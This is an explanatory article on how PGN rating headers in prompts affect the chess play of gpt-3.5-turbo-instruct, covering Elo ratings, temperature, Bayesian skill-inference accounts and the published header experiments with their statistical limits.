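# Prompting language models with rating headers to elicit stronger chess play

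## Game notation, ratings and the 2023 discovery

In September 2023, users of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a language model that OpenAI had built to continue English text, found that it could play whole games of chess. By most estimates, it played at about 1,750 to 1,800 Elo, roughly the level of a good club player. Users gave the model the start of a written game record, usually headed with the names of famous grandmasters and their high ratings, and let it supply the next move. OpenAI's chat models, including GPT-4, played far worse.

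The 2023 discovery showed that the model plays chess well when the prompt has a header with the names and ratings of two of the best players in history. It did not show that the names and ratings explain the good play, which would require comparing that header with other headers, or with none. Many people nonetheless concluded that the header was responsible, because a language model predicts text and so should continue the record of a game between such players with the moves they would make. On this view, the header is a means of capability elicitation, the search for the prompt, format or training that brings out a model's best performance.

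### A game record as a prompt

Chess players store games in Portable Game Notation (PGN), a plain-text format that readers of the internet newsgroup rec.games.chess drew up so that chess programs could exchange games. A PGN record has a header of tags in square brackets, followed by the numbered moves (*Portable Game Notation Specification and Implementation Guide*, 1994). In *Playing chess with large language models* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Carlini used a very short header.

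| Line of the prompt | What it records |
|---|---|
| `[White "Garry Kasparov"]` | The player of the white pieces, a former world champion |
| `[Black "Magnus Carlsen"]` | The player of the black pieces, another world champion |
| `[Result "1/2-1/2"]` | A draw; the result comes before the first move |
| `[WhiteElo "2900"]` | White's rating, higher than any human has reached |
| `[BlackElo "2800"]` | Black's rating |
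| `1. e4` | White's first move, a pawn to the square e4 |

A rating header gives the players' ratings, and often their names and titles. Ratings are optional in PGN. The standard requires seven tags for archived games (event, site, date, round, white, black and result), and its compact format for bulk storage includes only those seven. A large collection of real games can therefore be valid PGN and contain no ratings.

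To get a move, a program sends the text to the model and requests the next few characters. After `1. e4`, the model outputs e5, a standard reply. The program adds that move and White's next move to the record, then sends the whole text again, including the header, and repeats this until the game ends. The model has no board and retains nothing between requests, so it has to reconstruct the position from the list of moves each time.

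The model outputs its moves as text, which causes some odd errors. In one of Carlini's games, the record ended with kingside castling, written O-O, with no space after it. The model continued with "-O", which turned the move into O-O-O, castling on the other side. Experimenters also have to decide how much text to accept. In *Debunking the Chessboard*, Acher (2023) capped the output at five or six tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), because a typical move has about three characters but a pawn promotion such as exd8=Q has more. When the model outputs an illegal move, some experimenters count it as a loss, while others replace the move or ask the model again, and this choice affects the resulting rating.

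### What a rating measures

An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, defined so that the difference between two ratings predicts the score between the players. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, then A's expected score per game, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth ½, is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

A player rated 1,800 has an expected score of 0.64 against an opponent rated 1,700, and of 0.24 against one rated 2,000. The formula can also estimate a rating from results. A newcomer who scores 36 percent against opponents rated 1,850 is playing at about 1,750. Experimenters rated the model in much the same way, mostly from games against Stockfish, a very strong open-source chess engine whose skill level they can lower.

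A rating estimated from these games can be no more accurate than the opponents' ratings. The published strengths of Stockfish's weaker settings are estimates, calibrated for a particular version of the engine. Acher also warns that limiting the engine's search time makes its strength depend on the computer and what else is running on it.

A rating has meaning only within the pool of players who earned it against one another. The formula uses only differences between ratings, so adding 300 points to every player would change no prediction. FIDE, the international chess federation, rates games from official tournaments. Lichess and Chess.com, two large chess sites, rate games played on their own servers, each with its own starting values and updating rules. Lichess ratings tend to be higher than FIDE ratings, by an amount that varies with the player's level. Acher at first thought 1,750 corresponded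 to the top 30 percent of Lichess players at blitz, a fast form of the game. After a reader pointed out the difference in scales, he revised this to the top 15 percent for a FIDE rating of 1,750. A claim of "1,800 Elo" that doesn't name the scale can be misread by a similar amount.

### Completion models, chat models and temperature

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token across a huge body of text. A completion model receives raw text and continues it, with no conversation format. A chat model has had further training to answer messages, and developers prompt it with system, user and assistant turns. OpenAI offered its completion interface from June 2020 and its chat interface from March 2023. By that July, the chat interface accounted for 97 percent of the company's GPT usage, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability*. The difference matters for chess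 because a completion model can take a PGN record exactly as a database would store it, while a chat model receives the record, or the separate moves, inside messages.

OpenAI described gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as "InstructGPT-style" and said that its training resembled that of text-davinci-003, an older completion model. This means that after pretraining, the company trained it further to follow written instructions. Some early reports called it a pure completion model, but this is accurate only for its interface. The chat models also had extra training, so comparing them with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is not a comparison between modified models and a purely pretrained one. OpenAI has not published the details of the extra training for either kind.

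Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses text. The model gives each possible next token a probability. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T, rescales the results to add up to one, and draws a token. If three moves, each a single token, have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, the program draws them in those proportions at temperature 1. At 0.8, the proportions become about 65, 28 and 7 percent, so roughly one move in three is still not the most probable one. At 0, the program always picks the most probable move.

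In chess, those second choices weaken play considerably. Counting illegal moves as losses, Acher got a rating of 1,742 for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct at temperature 0 and 1,519 at 0.8, although fewer than a quarter of his games against Stockfish used the higher setting. If two experiments differ in both temperature and header, a gap that large could easily hide or imitate an effect of the header.

### The reports of September 2023

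Grant Slatton, a programmer, had already tried to build a chess bot on GPT-4. He gave it long instructions and descriptions of the board, let it reason step by step, and hoped it would play at about 1,000 Elo. The bot lost badly to an engine that looks only one move ahead. Another user advised him to prompt the model with little more than a list of moves instead.

OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on 18 September 2023. The same day, Slatton (2023) reported that it played at a rating of around 1,800. His prompt imitated the PGN record of a grandmaster game, a style he credited to a user called zswitten, and he typed in the opponent's moves by hand. The model beat Stockfish level 4 on Lichess and lost a respectable game to level 5. He put those levels at 1,700 and 2,000. The model attempted no illegal moves.

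A few games are weak evidence for a rating. By the Elo formula, a 1,600 player would still score 0.36 per game against a 1,700 opponent, so a win over level 4 does little to separate 1,600 from 1,800. The 1,800 figure did have some independent support, because Boris Power, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, had earlier given about 1,800 as an unpublished rating. Slatton took him to be talking about GPT-4, and guessed that the underlying GPT-4 could play too but that the chat training had interfered.

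Slatton also noticed that in games the model lost, it could still predict the Stockfish move that exploited its own blunder. He inferred that a small amount of search, in which a program checks each candidate move against the likely reply, might raise the model's rating above 2,000. Nobody in the thread tested this, but the observation suggests that the model can work out more about a position than the move it writes down shows.

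Others quickly reproduced the result. One user's script, again with a PGN prompt, beat level 4. A second user ran 150 games against Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4, also estimated a rating of about 1,800, and found that 99.7 percent of some 8,000 moves were legal. The remainder is around 24 illegal moves in 180 games, enough to lose up to one game in eight if an illegal move forfeits the game. A third user gave away pieces and played awkward moves to reach positions that were unlikely to be in the training data, and the model made no illegal moves in the whole game. On the forum LessWrong, an editor's note on *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* said the post was out of date and gave a range of 1,800 to 2,000. Acher's 1,750 give or take 50, the most careful of the early estimates, is at the lower end of all these.

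Carlini published his account on 22 September. He had written a small program that let the model act as an ordinary chess engine, and connected it to Lichess as a bot that anyone with an account could challenge. He described himself as a very casual player, and he lost to it. He saw no illegal moves in at least a few thousand, a better record than the 99.7 percent above. Differences in how the two programs prompted the model and read its output may explain some of the gap.

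He also tested the model on several thousand tactical puzzles from Lichess. A puzzle usually gives only a position, but the model plays well only from a full game record, so he traced each puzzle to its original game and supplied the moves leading up to it. The model passed only if it found the whole solution. It solved one puzzle rated 2,600 but failed others he considered trivial, so its skill is too uneven for a single rating to describe well.

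Carlini's prompt became one of the best-known examples of a rating header, but he thought the header made little difference. On whether the high ratings matter, he wrote "Actually not that much", and he declined to run the comparison because he was writing a blog post and not a research paper. His remark is an impression from play, and he gave no numbers to support it, but it does mean that the belief in the header's power did not come from him.

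### What OpenAI has disclosed about the training data

When someone in Slatton's thread asked how much chess the model had seen in training, he answered that nobody outside OpenAI knew. Another user pointed to a chess test that someone had added to OpenAI's public collection of evaluations six months earlier. The test's presence there is not evidence that OpenAI trained a model on chess to do well on it.

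A partial answer came in December 2023 in an OpenAI paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, using chess puzzles as one of their test tasks. In an appendix, they disclose that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN, all with players rated 1,800 or higher. The programmer Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, quotes the passage and takes this as the likely reason other companies' models had shown no talent for chess up to then.

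The disclosure about the filter covers GPT-4, which played badly as a chat model. Burns and colleagues note that their series of models shares GPT-4's pretraining data and does not include GPT-3.5. OpenAI's page for *gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct*, which played well, gives a knowledge cutoff of September 2021 and does not mention chess. Given how the model plays, it is reasonable to guess that it was trained on a similar collection of games, but there is no record of this.

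Even for GPT-4, the two sentences in the appendix leave out most of what a study of headers would need. They do not specify the rating scale, and a player rated 1,800 on Lichess is weaker than one rated 1,800 by FIDE. They also leave unclear whether the training data included the headers. OpenAI must have had the ratings in some form to filter by them, but it could then have trained on the moves alone. In that case, the model would have had to learn what a `WhiteElo` tag means from chess games elsewhere in its training text.

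If the filter meant that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct learned mostly from games above 1,800, the model rarely saw the kind of game that a header with ratings of 1,200 describes, and a test may fail to produce weak play whatever the header contains. With headers giving ratings of 2,800 and 2,900, the model played at about 1,750, well below the ratings in the headers and near the bottom of the range that the filter let through for GPT-4.

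### Access to the model

Outsiders can no longer easily settle these questions by experiment. On 26 September 2025 OpenAI announced that it would retire gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and its two remaining base completion models, babbage-002 and davinci-002. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page set the shutdown for 28 September 2026, and a later OpenAI list of models awaiting shutdown omits gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Once shut down, a model stops accepting requests through the standard interface. Microsoft, which also hosted the model, had scheduled its retirement for 11 November 2025. The remaining versions of gpt-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo, the chat models in the 2023 comparison, had a shutdown date of 23 October 2026.

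OpenAI has never released the weights of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, though it says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a retired model. Without such an arrangement, nobody can rerun the original games with a different header, so the only evidence of whether the header affected this model's play comes from matches people played while it was available.

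## Why a rating header could change the moves

Game records contain bad moves as well as good ones, so a model trained on them learns to predict both. If a record looks like a game between beginners, a beginner's mistake is often the best guess for the next move, even if the model could have found a stronger move. Skill inference is the hypothesis that a model estimates the players' strength from its context and predicts moves of that strength. If this is true, high ratings in the header should raise the estimate and improve the play.

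Carlini made a version of this argument in 2023, but about the moves rather than the header. He speculated that when an opponent plays strange moves, the model might "believe" it is reading a game between weak players and predict weaker moves. He also suggested that strange moves might instead disrupt the model's internal representation of the board.

### Skill inference as a formula

The hypothesis can be written as

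P(move | context) = Σₛ P(s | context) × P(move | s, position)

Here s is a skill level, and the sum runs over all levels. P(s | context) is the probability of that level given the header and the moves so far. P(move | s, position) is how often players of that level choose the move in the current position. The prediction is therefore an average of what players at each level would do, weighted by how probable each level is.

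The header and the earlier moves both affect P(s | context), but the header doesn't affect P(move | s, position), which the model learned in training. On this account, a header can shift probability towards the best play the model has learned to predict, but can't make the model play better than that.

The general form of the equation comes from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021). *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* tries to explain how a language model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt without changing its weights. In their account, every training document has a hidden "concept", such as the usual structure of a short biography, and a model must infer the concept to predict the text well. Its output is then an average over the possible concepts. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) writes this average as a sum in which each term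 has one factor for inferring the hidden variable and another for predicting the text once that variable is known. In chess, the hidden variable would be the players' strength.

The formula above includes only the skill level and the position, whereas Xie and colleagues let the output depend on the whole prompt as well as the concept. One of Carlini's tests shows why this difference matters. He gave the model his usual grandmaster header, followed by the opening moves of the Bongcloud, a joke in which White brings out the king on move two. The model brought out its own king in reply, one of the worst moves available. Strong players also do this when they are joking, as Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura both did in one of their games. The model's reply may therefore reflect only that the prompt looked like a joke game, and whether a game is a joke is a different hidden variable from skill.

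Xie and colleagues also assume that the model fits its training data perfectly, and they prove their results for simplified, artificial text, so the formula describes an ideal predictor. OpenAI trained gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct further to follow instructions, which could have moved it away from that ideal in either direction.

### How the header and the moves combine

Bayes' rule gives P(s | context), and it is easiest to calculate using odds. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the starting odds that the players are strong by how much more likely that evidence is from strong players than from weak ones. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) use this additive form to model the effect of a prompt.

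Suppose that players are either strong or weak, and that a header raises the probability that they are strong from 50 to 95 percent. This multiplies the odds that they are strong by 19. Suppose too that strong players blunder on 2 percent of their moves and weak players on 20 percent. Each blunder then divides the odds by ten. The table ignores the sound moves between blunders.

| Blunders so far | Strong players, with header | Chance that the next move is a blunder | Strong players, no header | Chance that the next move is a blunder |
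|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 3% | 50% | 11% |
| 1 | 66% | 8% | 9% | 18% |
| 2 | 16% | 17% | 1% | 20% |

The header cuts the blunder rate by almost three quarters when the game has no blunders yet. After two blunders it makes little difference, because the moves outweigh it. The model's own blunders are among those moves, so on this account one blunder makes the next more likely.

Sound moves are also evidence that the players are strong. In this example, strong players avoid a blunder on 98 percent of their moves and weak players on 80 percent, so each sound move multiplies the odds by 1.225. About 15 sound moves provide as much evidence as the header. After those moves, a model with no header would also put the probability that the players are strong at about 95 percent, so adding a header could raise it by less than 5 points.

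Real games should reveal strength more slowly at first, because players of very different levels memorise the same openings. The main theoretical result of Xie and colleagues similarly requires the hidden concepts to be distinguishable, meaning they lead to sufficiently different text. Players rated 1,200 and 2,400 would meet this condition within a game more easily than players rated 1,700 and 1,800.

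Language models also seem to give accumulating evidence less weight than Bayes' rule would. Bigelow and colleagues fit real models well by assuming that the weight of evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples. If two blunders counted as only 1.4, for instance, the probability that the players are strong after a header and two blunders would be 43 percent instead of 16. The study used prompts of repeated questions and answers, so the size of any such discount in chess is unknown.

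The example also treats the two players as equally strong. In a test, the opponent is usually an engine, and its blunders are direct evidence only about its own side. They are also indirect evidence about the model's side, because people mostly play opponents near their own level. In a LessWrong discussion, *What is the most impressive game LLMs can play well?*, one commenter used this idea to question tests in which language models had failed to beat an opponent that moved at random, suggesting that the random moves spoil the "implied persona" of a strong player. Another objected that most records of a random player probably show it losing badly to a better one, so a model should predict strong moves against it. The reply was that such records are rare. A few minutes of searching turned up one game on Reddit, which doesn't settle the matter.

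### Whether models make this kind of inference

Theoretical work from 2026 supports the general idea in simplified settings. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) shows that, for a simplified version of the transformer (the design behind current language models), the best way to learn from a prompt is to infer a hidden variable that all parts of the prompt share. The analysis assumes that the parts are independent once that variable is known, but chess moves are not, because each depends on the position. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) shows that transformers can learn to estimate the weights of a mixture from the prompt, again on artificial data. In chess, *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) reports signs that small models trained only on lists of moves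 internally estimate player strength.

These results concern inference from the body of a text. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) report the most useful experiment on headers in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* They trained small models on artificial sentences generated from 32 possible grammars. In some training runs, half the sentences began with labels that identified the grammar in full or in part. The labels improved prediction substantially when they were also present at test time. Without labels at test time, these models predicted no better on average than models trained without labels.

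Training with labels also made models worse at completing short, unlabeled text. Given the first five tokens of a sentence and no label, models trained without labels completed it grammatically 81 percent of the time, while models trained with full labels never did. With 50 tokens, the two kinds of model scored 83 and 82 percent. Higuchi and colleagues explain this by splitting the prediction into two steps: working out the label from the text, then predicting the text given the label. A model that is often given the label learns the first step less well.

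If the same holds for chess, a model trained on games with rating tags could be poor at estimating a player's strength from a few moves. Removing the header would then hurt its early moves more than the Bayesian example implies, but make little difference later. But this experiment used only correct labels, so it doesn't show what a model does when a grandmaster's rating appears above a beginner's moves.

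### Models trained to act on a label

Rating headers closely resemble the return tokens in Decision Transformers, a method from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act so as to earn reward. Each training example includes a token for its return, the total reward that followed. The model learns which actions go with which returns, and at test time the user supplies the token for a high return. *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (2023) describes a simple version that sorts returns into bins, trains with one token per bin, and then always uses the token for the top bin. This is much like training on rated games and then prompting with the highest rating. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places the method in a broader family called reinforcement learning via supervised learning.

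One known limit of the method is that a model can't reliably reproduce high-return behaviour missing from its data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls asking for a return far above anything in the data "an extrapolation request", because nothing in the training determines what the model will then do. Asking for a rating of 2900 may be such a request, since no human has reached it in classical (slow) chess. The model might respond as it would to 2800, or in a way unrelated to strength.

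Even a realistic rating may not help in every position. Grandmasters seldom reach the positions that follow two early blunders, so a model has few examples of how they would play there. The header could lead an ideal predictor to infer that the players are strong, but the predictor could still have a poor estimate of what strong players would do. That estimate is P(move | s, position), which the header does not affect.

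Return tokens resemble the result tag in a game record more than the rating tag, since a return and a result each give the outcome of a single episode. A player may win with a dubious gamble because the opponent misses the refutation, so a model that predicts the moves of winners will predict some lucky gambles. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes more generally that a high target return favours actions with a large possible payoff over those with the best average. Asking for a high rating reduces this problem because a rating reflects many games, which averages out much of the luck. Carlini's header combined very high ratings with a draw, so if the result tag has any effect, he was asking for strong play in a game that neither side won.

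*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) reaches the more favourable conclusion that predicting successful players' actions is a cautious improvement on predicting everyone's, provided the measure of success matches the goal. The improvement is small when the choice of action has little effect on success. For example, in a position with five reasonable moves, winners and losers choose among them in nearly the same proportions, so asking for a winner's move changes little.

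### Why a header might do little

Even if models infer the players' skill, a rating header could have almost no effect. If nearly all the training games are by strong players, as OpenAI's filter ensured for GPT-4, the model may have no weak style to switch away from. Carlini thought that most games posted online are of high quality even without a filter, and that this was why predicting the next move came close to playing a good one.

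In the earlier example, suppose the probability that the players are strong is already 99 percent without a header. Adding the header raises it to 99.95 percent and lowers the chance of a blunder from about 2.2 to 2.0 percent. Detecting such a small difference would take a very large number of games.

A low temperature can also hide the header's effect. Suppose strong players choose a certain move 70 percent of the time and weak players choose it 40 percent of the time. At temperature 1, the model plays it 68.5 percent of the time with the header and 55 percent without. At temperature 0, if the move is the most common choice in both groups, the model always plays it, with or without the header.

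At temperature 0, a header can change the move only where strong and weak players favour different moves. Suppose strong players choose move A 50 percent of the time and move B 30 percent, while weak players choose A 20 percent of the time and B 60 percent. The model then plays A only if the probability that the players are strong is above two thirds. That probability is 50 percent without a header, so the model plays B, and 95 percent with one, so it plays A. After a single blunder, the probability falls to just under 66 percent even with the header, and the model returns to B.

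Temperature 0 can also raise the general level of play by removing mistakes that players make only occasionally, which is how some models play better than the players whose games they trained on. The model always plays its most likely move at this setting, so a test can detect the header's effect only in positions where the header changes that move. At a higher temperature, every position where strong and weak players differ contributes to the measured effect, but the randomness in move choice adds noise, so the experimenter needs more games.

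### Format, identity and strength

A line such as `[White "Garry Kasparov"]` marks the text as a game record, names a player, and implies that this player is very strong. The rating tag states the strength directly. Only the evidence about strength is relevant to inferring skill, but a grandmaster header supplies all three kinds of information together.

The prompt's format matters because a language model's training text includes many kinds of writing about chess. After a bare `1. e4`, the text might continue with the opponent's move, a comment on the opening or a paragraph from a beginner's guide. A header makes a game record much more likely. The moves themselves soon have the same effect, since few other kinds of text contain ten numbered moves in a row without commentary.

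A player's name can affect a model's moves in ways unrelated to the strength it implies. Kasparov had favourite openings, and a model given his name might predict these without playing them any better than others. The name might also work as a label for a group of texts, as web addresses did in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*.

That 2025 paper reports that putting a suitable address before a prompt can steer a model trained this way. Scrambled addresses with no readable meaning worked just as well in training, which suggests that the addresses helped mainly by grouping texts from the same source. By analogy, a model could associate "Kasparov" or "2900" with a collection of professional games without treating 2900 as greater than 2700.

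Developers now add some of these cues to training texts. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a language model of that name, describes training texts that each begin with a line giving the content type, language, domain and source. Such a line could identify a text as a web page or a book, but it does not include the author's chess strength.

An experimenter can separate the cues by changing one at a time. A header with question marks for the names and no ratings supplies only the format. Adding ratings indicates the players' strength without identifying them. Giving Kasparov a rating of 1,200 makes the strength and identity cues conflict. The separation is still imperfect because ratings are optional in PGN, so any rating tag, whatever its number, may suggest a tournament or a chess site.

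### What each account predicts

The alternative to skill inference is that the header only supplies a familiar format. On this view, the model plays one kind of chess, as well as it can, once the prompt looks enough like the game records it trained on. The same mathematics applies, but the hidden variable is the type of document instead of the players' strength. *LLM Chess* (2025), a benchmark that tests language models on full games, found that performance varied widely with the format of the prompt and conversation. This makes the format explanation plausible but isn't evidence against skill inference, since a model could be sensitive to both.

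| Prompt | If the model infers skill from the header | If the header only supplies the format |
|---|---|---|
| No header | Play between the other two at first, moving up or down with the quality of the moves | Somewhat worse play, or more illegal moves, unless the list of moves is a familiar enough format |
| Low-rating header | The weakest play, but with legal moves | The same play as with high ratings |
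| High-rating header | The strongest play, up to the best the model has learned | The same play as with low ratings |

Comparing low and high ratings is the most informative test, because both prompts have the same format. Either account could explain a difference between a grandmaster header and no header. The types of error also help tell the accounts apart. Records of weak players' games contain poor moves but hardly any illegal ones, so a model that imitates them should lose pieces while still following the rules. A model confused by the format should produce more illegal moves, or text that isn't a move.

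If the low-rating header produces clearly weaker play, the format account is wrong or at least incomplete. Equal play under the two headers would be strong evidence against skill inference only if the model is known to have learned from enough weak games and was tested at a temperature above 0, over enough games to detect a small difference. Even in such a test, skill inference predicts that the gap between the headers is widest in the opening moves and shrinks as the moves played give the model more evidence of the players' skill.

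## Matches played with different headers

Nobody appears to have published matches in which gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played under both low and high ratings. Two narrower studies varied the header. In 2023, Acher ran games against Stockfish under two headers, both describing grandmasters, and found no difference in strength. Siu and Istead (2026), in *UniMaia*, gave the model four kinds of header and counted how often it chose the move a human player had made. Its match rate was about one percentage point higher when the header gave the players' real ratings than when it named Carlsen and Kasparov.

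Carlini's remark that high ratings matter "not that much" came before both studies. He had played a few dozen games against the model and doesn't mention trying other headers. The program he released does use a slightly different header from the one in his post. As Siu and Istead point out, it lists Carlsen as White, rated 2900, and Kasparov as Black, rated 2800, and has no result tag. Both headers describe a game between two world champions, so even a careful comparison would reveal little about the effect of the ratings.

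### Two grandmaster headers against Stockfish

Acher wrote *Debunking the Chessboard* partly in reply to claims on X that a header naming Carlsen would force the model to play well. He tested these claims with a second header, which he called the altered prompt.

| | Original header | Altered header |
|---|---|---|
| Event | World Championship match, Los Angeles | "Chess tournament", Rennes |
| White | Carlsen, Magnus (2885) | MVL, Magnus (2737) |
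| Black | Nepomniachtchi, Ian (2812) | Ivanchuk, Ian (2612) |
| Grandmaster titles and FIDE player numbers | Yes | No |
| Result | 1-0 (White wins) | 1-0 (White wins) |
| Number of tags | 17 | 9 |
| Model's rating, illegal moves counted as losses | 1742 | 1752 |
| Model's rating, games with an illegal move left out | 1789 | 1808 |

The altered names combine the first names of the two players in the original header with "MVL", the usual nickname of the French grandmaster Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, and "Ivanchuk", the surname of a Ukrainian grandmaster. No people with these combined names exist, but the model played just as well with them as with the original names.

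The study's $100 budget paid for 878 games by four OpenAI models. In 439 of them, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played Stockfish from the normal starting position. Most of its other games either were against an opponent that moved at random or began from a random opening. Acher used Stockfish 16, searching to a depth of 20, at several skill levels with estimated ratings between 1,300 and 2,000. He had prepared a list of standard openings to keep the games from repeating, but found that Stockfish varied its play enough without it.

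He calculated the ratings with FIDE's method for a tournament performance, which takes the opponents' average rating and adjusts it by a number from a table, according to the player's score. The model scored 142 points over the 439 games, or 32 percent, which corresponds in FIDE's table to a rating 133 points below the opponents' average. The resulting rating was 1696, so the opponents must have averaged about 1829. The model's rating is lower here than in the table above because the 439 games include 101 at temperature 0.8.

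Acher concluded that the altered header had no significant effect on strength and that "there is no magic prompt". He still recommended giving the model a header, because it makes moves in chess notation the natural continuation. He had found early on that direct instructions, such as telling the model that it was playing a chess game, worked less well. But he reported no figures for those prompts and no games without a header, so the study doesn't measure what the header as a whole contributes.

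He also tried the altered header on text-davinci-003, the older completion model, and again saw no particular effect. That model played too badly for small changes in strength to show. It made an illegal move in 72 of its 73 games, which lasted 12 moves on average.

### How large an effect the study could have missed

The two ratings differ by only 10 points, but each has a margin of error that depends on the number of games. If a player scores a fraction p over n games, and draws are rare, the standard error of the rating is about

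174 / √(n × p × (1 − p))

The model probably scored about 38 percent at temperature 0, judging by its rating and its opponents' average rating. At that score, the standard error is 36 rating points for the 99 games with the altered header and 23 for the other 239 of the 338 games at temperature 0, which used the original header. The standard error of the difference is the square root of 36² + 23², or about 43 points.

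The 95 percent range is therefore about 85 points either side of the observed difference, so the model could have been anywhere from 75 points weaker to 95 points stronger with the altered header. The drop at temperature 0.8 was 223 points, about four times its standard error. The study was large enough to detect an effect of that size, but it could easily have missed one of 50 points.

Acher first gives 1742 as the rating for all games at temperature 0, and later as the rating for the original header alone. If the figure covers both headers, the original header alone would be rated about 1738, and the gap between the headers would be 14 points instead of 10, still well within the margin of error.

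The choice of opponents adds some uncertainty that the calculation leaves out. FIDE's method is accurate when all the opponents are about equally strong, but less accurate when their ratings range from 1,300 to 2,000. For a player whose true rating is 1,750, the method returns about 1,750 if every opponent is rated 1,700. If half the opponents are rated 1,300 and half 2,000, the player should score 93 percent against the first group and 19 percent against the second. The average score is 56 percent against an average rating of 1,650, and the method returns 1,693. Two headers with identical effects could therefore produce ratings more than 50 points apart if one of them met a wider spread of opponents.

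The main problem is that both headers describe very strong players, and a larger study with the same headers wouldn't have solved it. FIDE requires a rating of 2500 for the grandmaster title, and the lowest rating in either header is 2612. The average falls from about 2850 in the original header to 2675 in the altered one. If the model's strength followed the header point for point, its rating would have dropped by about 174 points, and the results rule out a drop that large. Such a close match was never likely, since the model played at about 1750 under both headers, far below the ratings they list.

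Skill inference predicts almost no difference between these headers, because an ideal predictor would be nearly certain from either one that the players are strong. The format account also predicts no difference. Acher's null result therefore does little to distinguish the two accounts, but it is good evidence against the narrower claim that the model plays its best only when the header includes Carlsen's name, a world championship or a grandmaster title.

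### Illegal moves and the result tag

Acher also concluded that neither the header nor the temperature had a significant effect on illegal moves. He counted 19 games with an illegal move under the altered header and 51 under the original. By temperature, there were 41 such games at 0 and 29 at 0.8. The groups differ in size, so comparing them requires rates rather than totals.

| Games against Stockfish | Games | Ended by an illegal move | Rate |
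|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0, original header | 239 | 22 | 9% |
| Temperature 0, altered header | 99 | 19 | 19% |
| Temperature 0.8, original header | 101 | 29 | 29% |

The table counts all 99 games with the altered header as played at temperature 0, because Acher's account implies they were. On these figures, the higher temperature roughly triples the rate for the original header. The altered header doubles it, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 1% of the time.

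The altered header may not have caused the "illegal moves" recorded under it, because most of them were effectively resignations. In 49 of the 439 games, the model wrote "1-0", which is how a game record ends when White wins, instead of a move. In 4 more it wrote "1-". The model was playing Black in all but one of the 49 games, so it was conceding. Of the 19 illegal outputs under the altered header, 16 were of this kind, and only two were moves that a piece could not make. If the model played Black more often in those games, or met stronger opponents, it would have resigned more often whatever the header contained. Acher doesn't break the games down by colour for each header.

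Both headers contain the tag `[Result "1-0"]`, which gives White as the winner before the first move. PGN records repeat the result after the last move, so a model continuing such a record can be expected to write "1-0" at some point. Acher checked 48 of the final positions with Stockfish. Of these, 19 had a forced checkmate, 25 had a decisive advantage for one side, and only 4 were unclear. If the model had played on and won all four unclear games, its rating over the 439 games would have risen by only about 7 points.

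The tag could also affect the moves themselves. A model playing Black under this header is continuing the record of a game that Black loses, so if it conditions on the outcome, it should play Black's moves a little worse. Counting illegal moves as losses, Acher rated the model at 1715 with White and 1671 with Black. White's advantage from moving first would alone produce a gap of roughly 60 points, since White scores about 54 or 55 percent in games between evenly matched strong players. The observed gap of 44 points therefore shows no sign of an extra handicap for Black, but no published match, including Acher's, varied the result tag alone.

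Leaving out games with illegal moves would make the comparison misleading, so the headers are better compared using ratings that count those games as losses. In most of them, the model resigned in a lost position. Excluding them therefore removes defeats, and removes proportionally more defeats for the altered header, which is probably why that header's lead grows from 10 points to 19 without these games.

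### Agreement with human moves under four headers

Siu and Istead were building a chess model that follows instructions in ordinary language, and they used gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct for comparison. They gave it the moves of real games up to some point and checked whether its next move was the one the human player had chosen. The program always took the model's most probable output, as at temperature 0, and replaced any illegal move with a random legal one. They report results for these kinds of prompt:

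- the grandmaster header from Carlini's program, with Carlsen at 2900 and Kasparov at 2800;
- the same header, followed by a description of the game in ordinary language;
- a similar description with the "original" header, presumably the one from the game's own record;
- a header with question marks for the names, the players' real ratings and the time control.

They tested these on several sets of positions. One has 19,606 positions from Lichess games played in January 2013, all in the 900 to 1,100 rating range. Three others have 25,000 positions each: a broad selection of Lichess games from 2023, games involving the site's most active accounts, and over-the-board games from 2020 to 2024. The next table shows the percentage of moves that matched, excluding each side's first five moves, which often follow memorised openings.

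| Prompt | Rated 900–1,100 | Lichess, 2023 | Most active accounts | Over the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster header | 45.3 | 53.5 | 48.4 | 55.6 |
| Grandmaster header and description | 45.8 | 54.1 | 48.5 | 55.6 |
| Original header and description | 45.8 | 54.1 | 48.5 | 55.4 |
| Real ratings and time control | 46.1 | 54.4 | 49.1 | 55.7 |

The header with real ratings scores highest in every column, but it beats the grandmaster header by less than a percentage point. On 127,852 positions from rapid games, including opening moves, it raised agreement from 52.5 to 53.7 percent. That gain is about six times its standard error, even if the two runs are treated as independent samples, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

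Small differences in procedure also matter at this scale. An earlier research team reported 53.7 percent agreement when it ran the model with a grandmaster header on a set of blitz games. On the same benchmark, Siu and Istead got 54.1 percent with that kind of header and 55.0 percent with the real ratings. The 0.4-point difference between the teams is almost half the 0.9-point difference between the headers.

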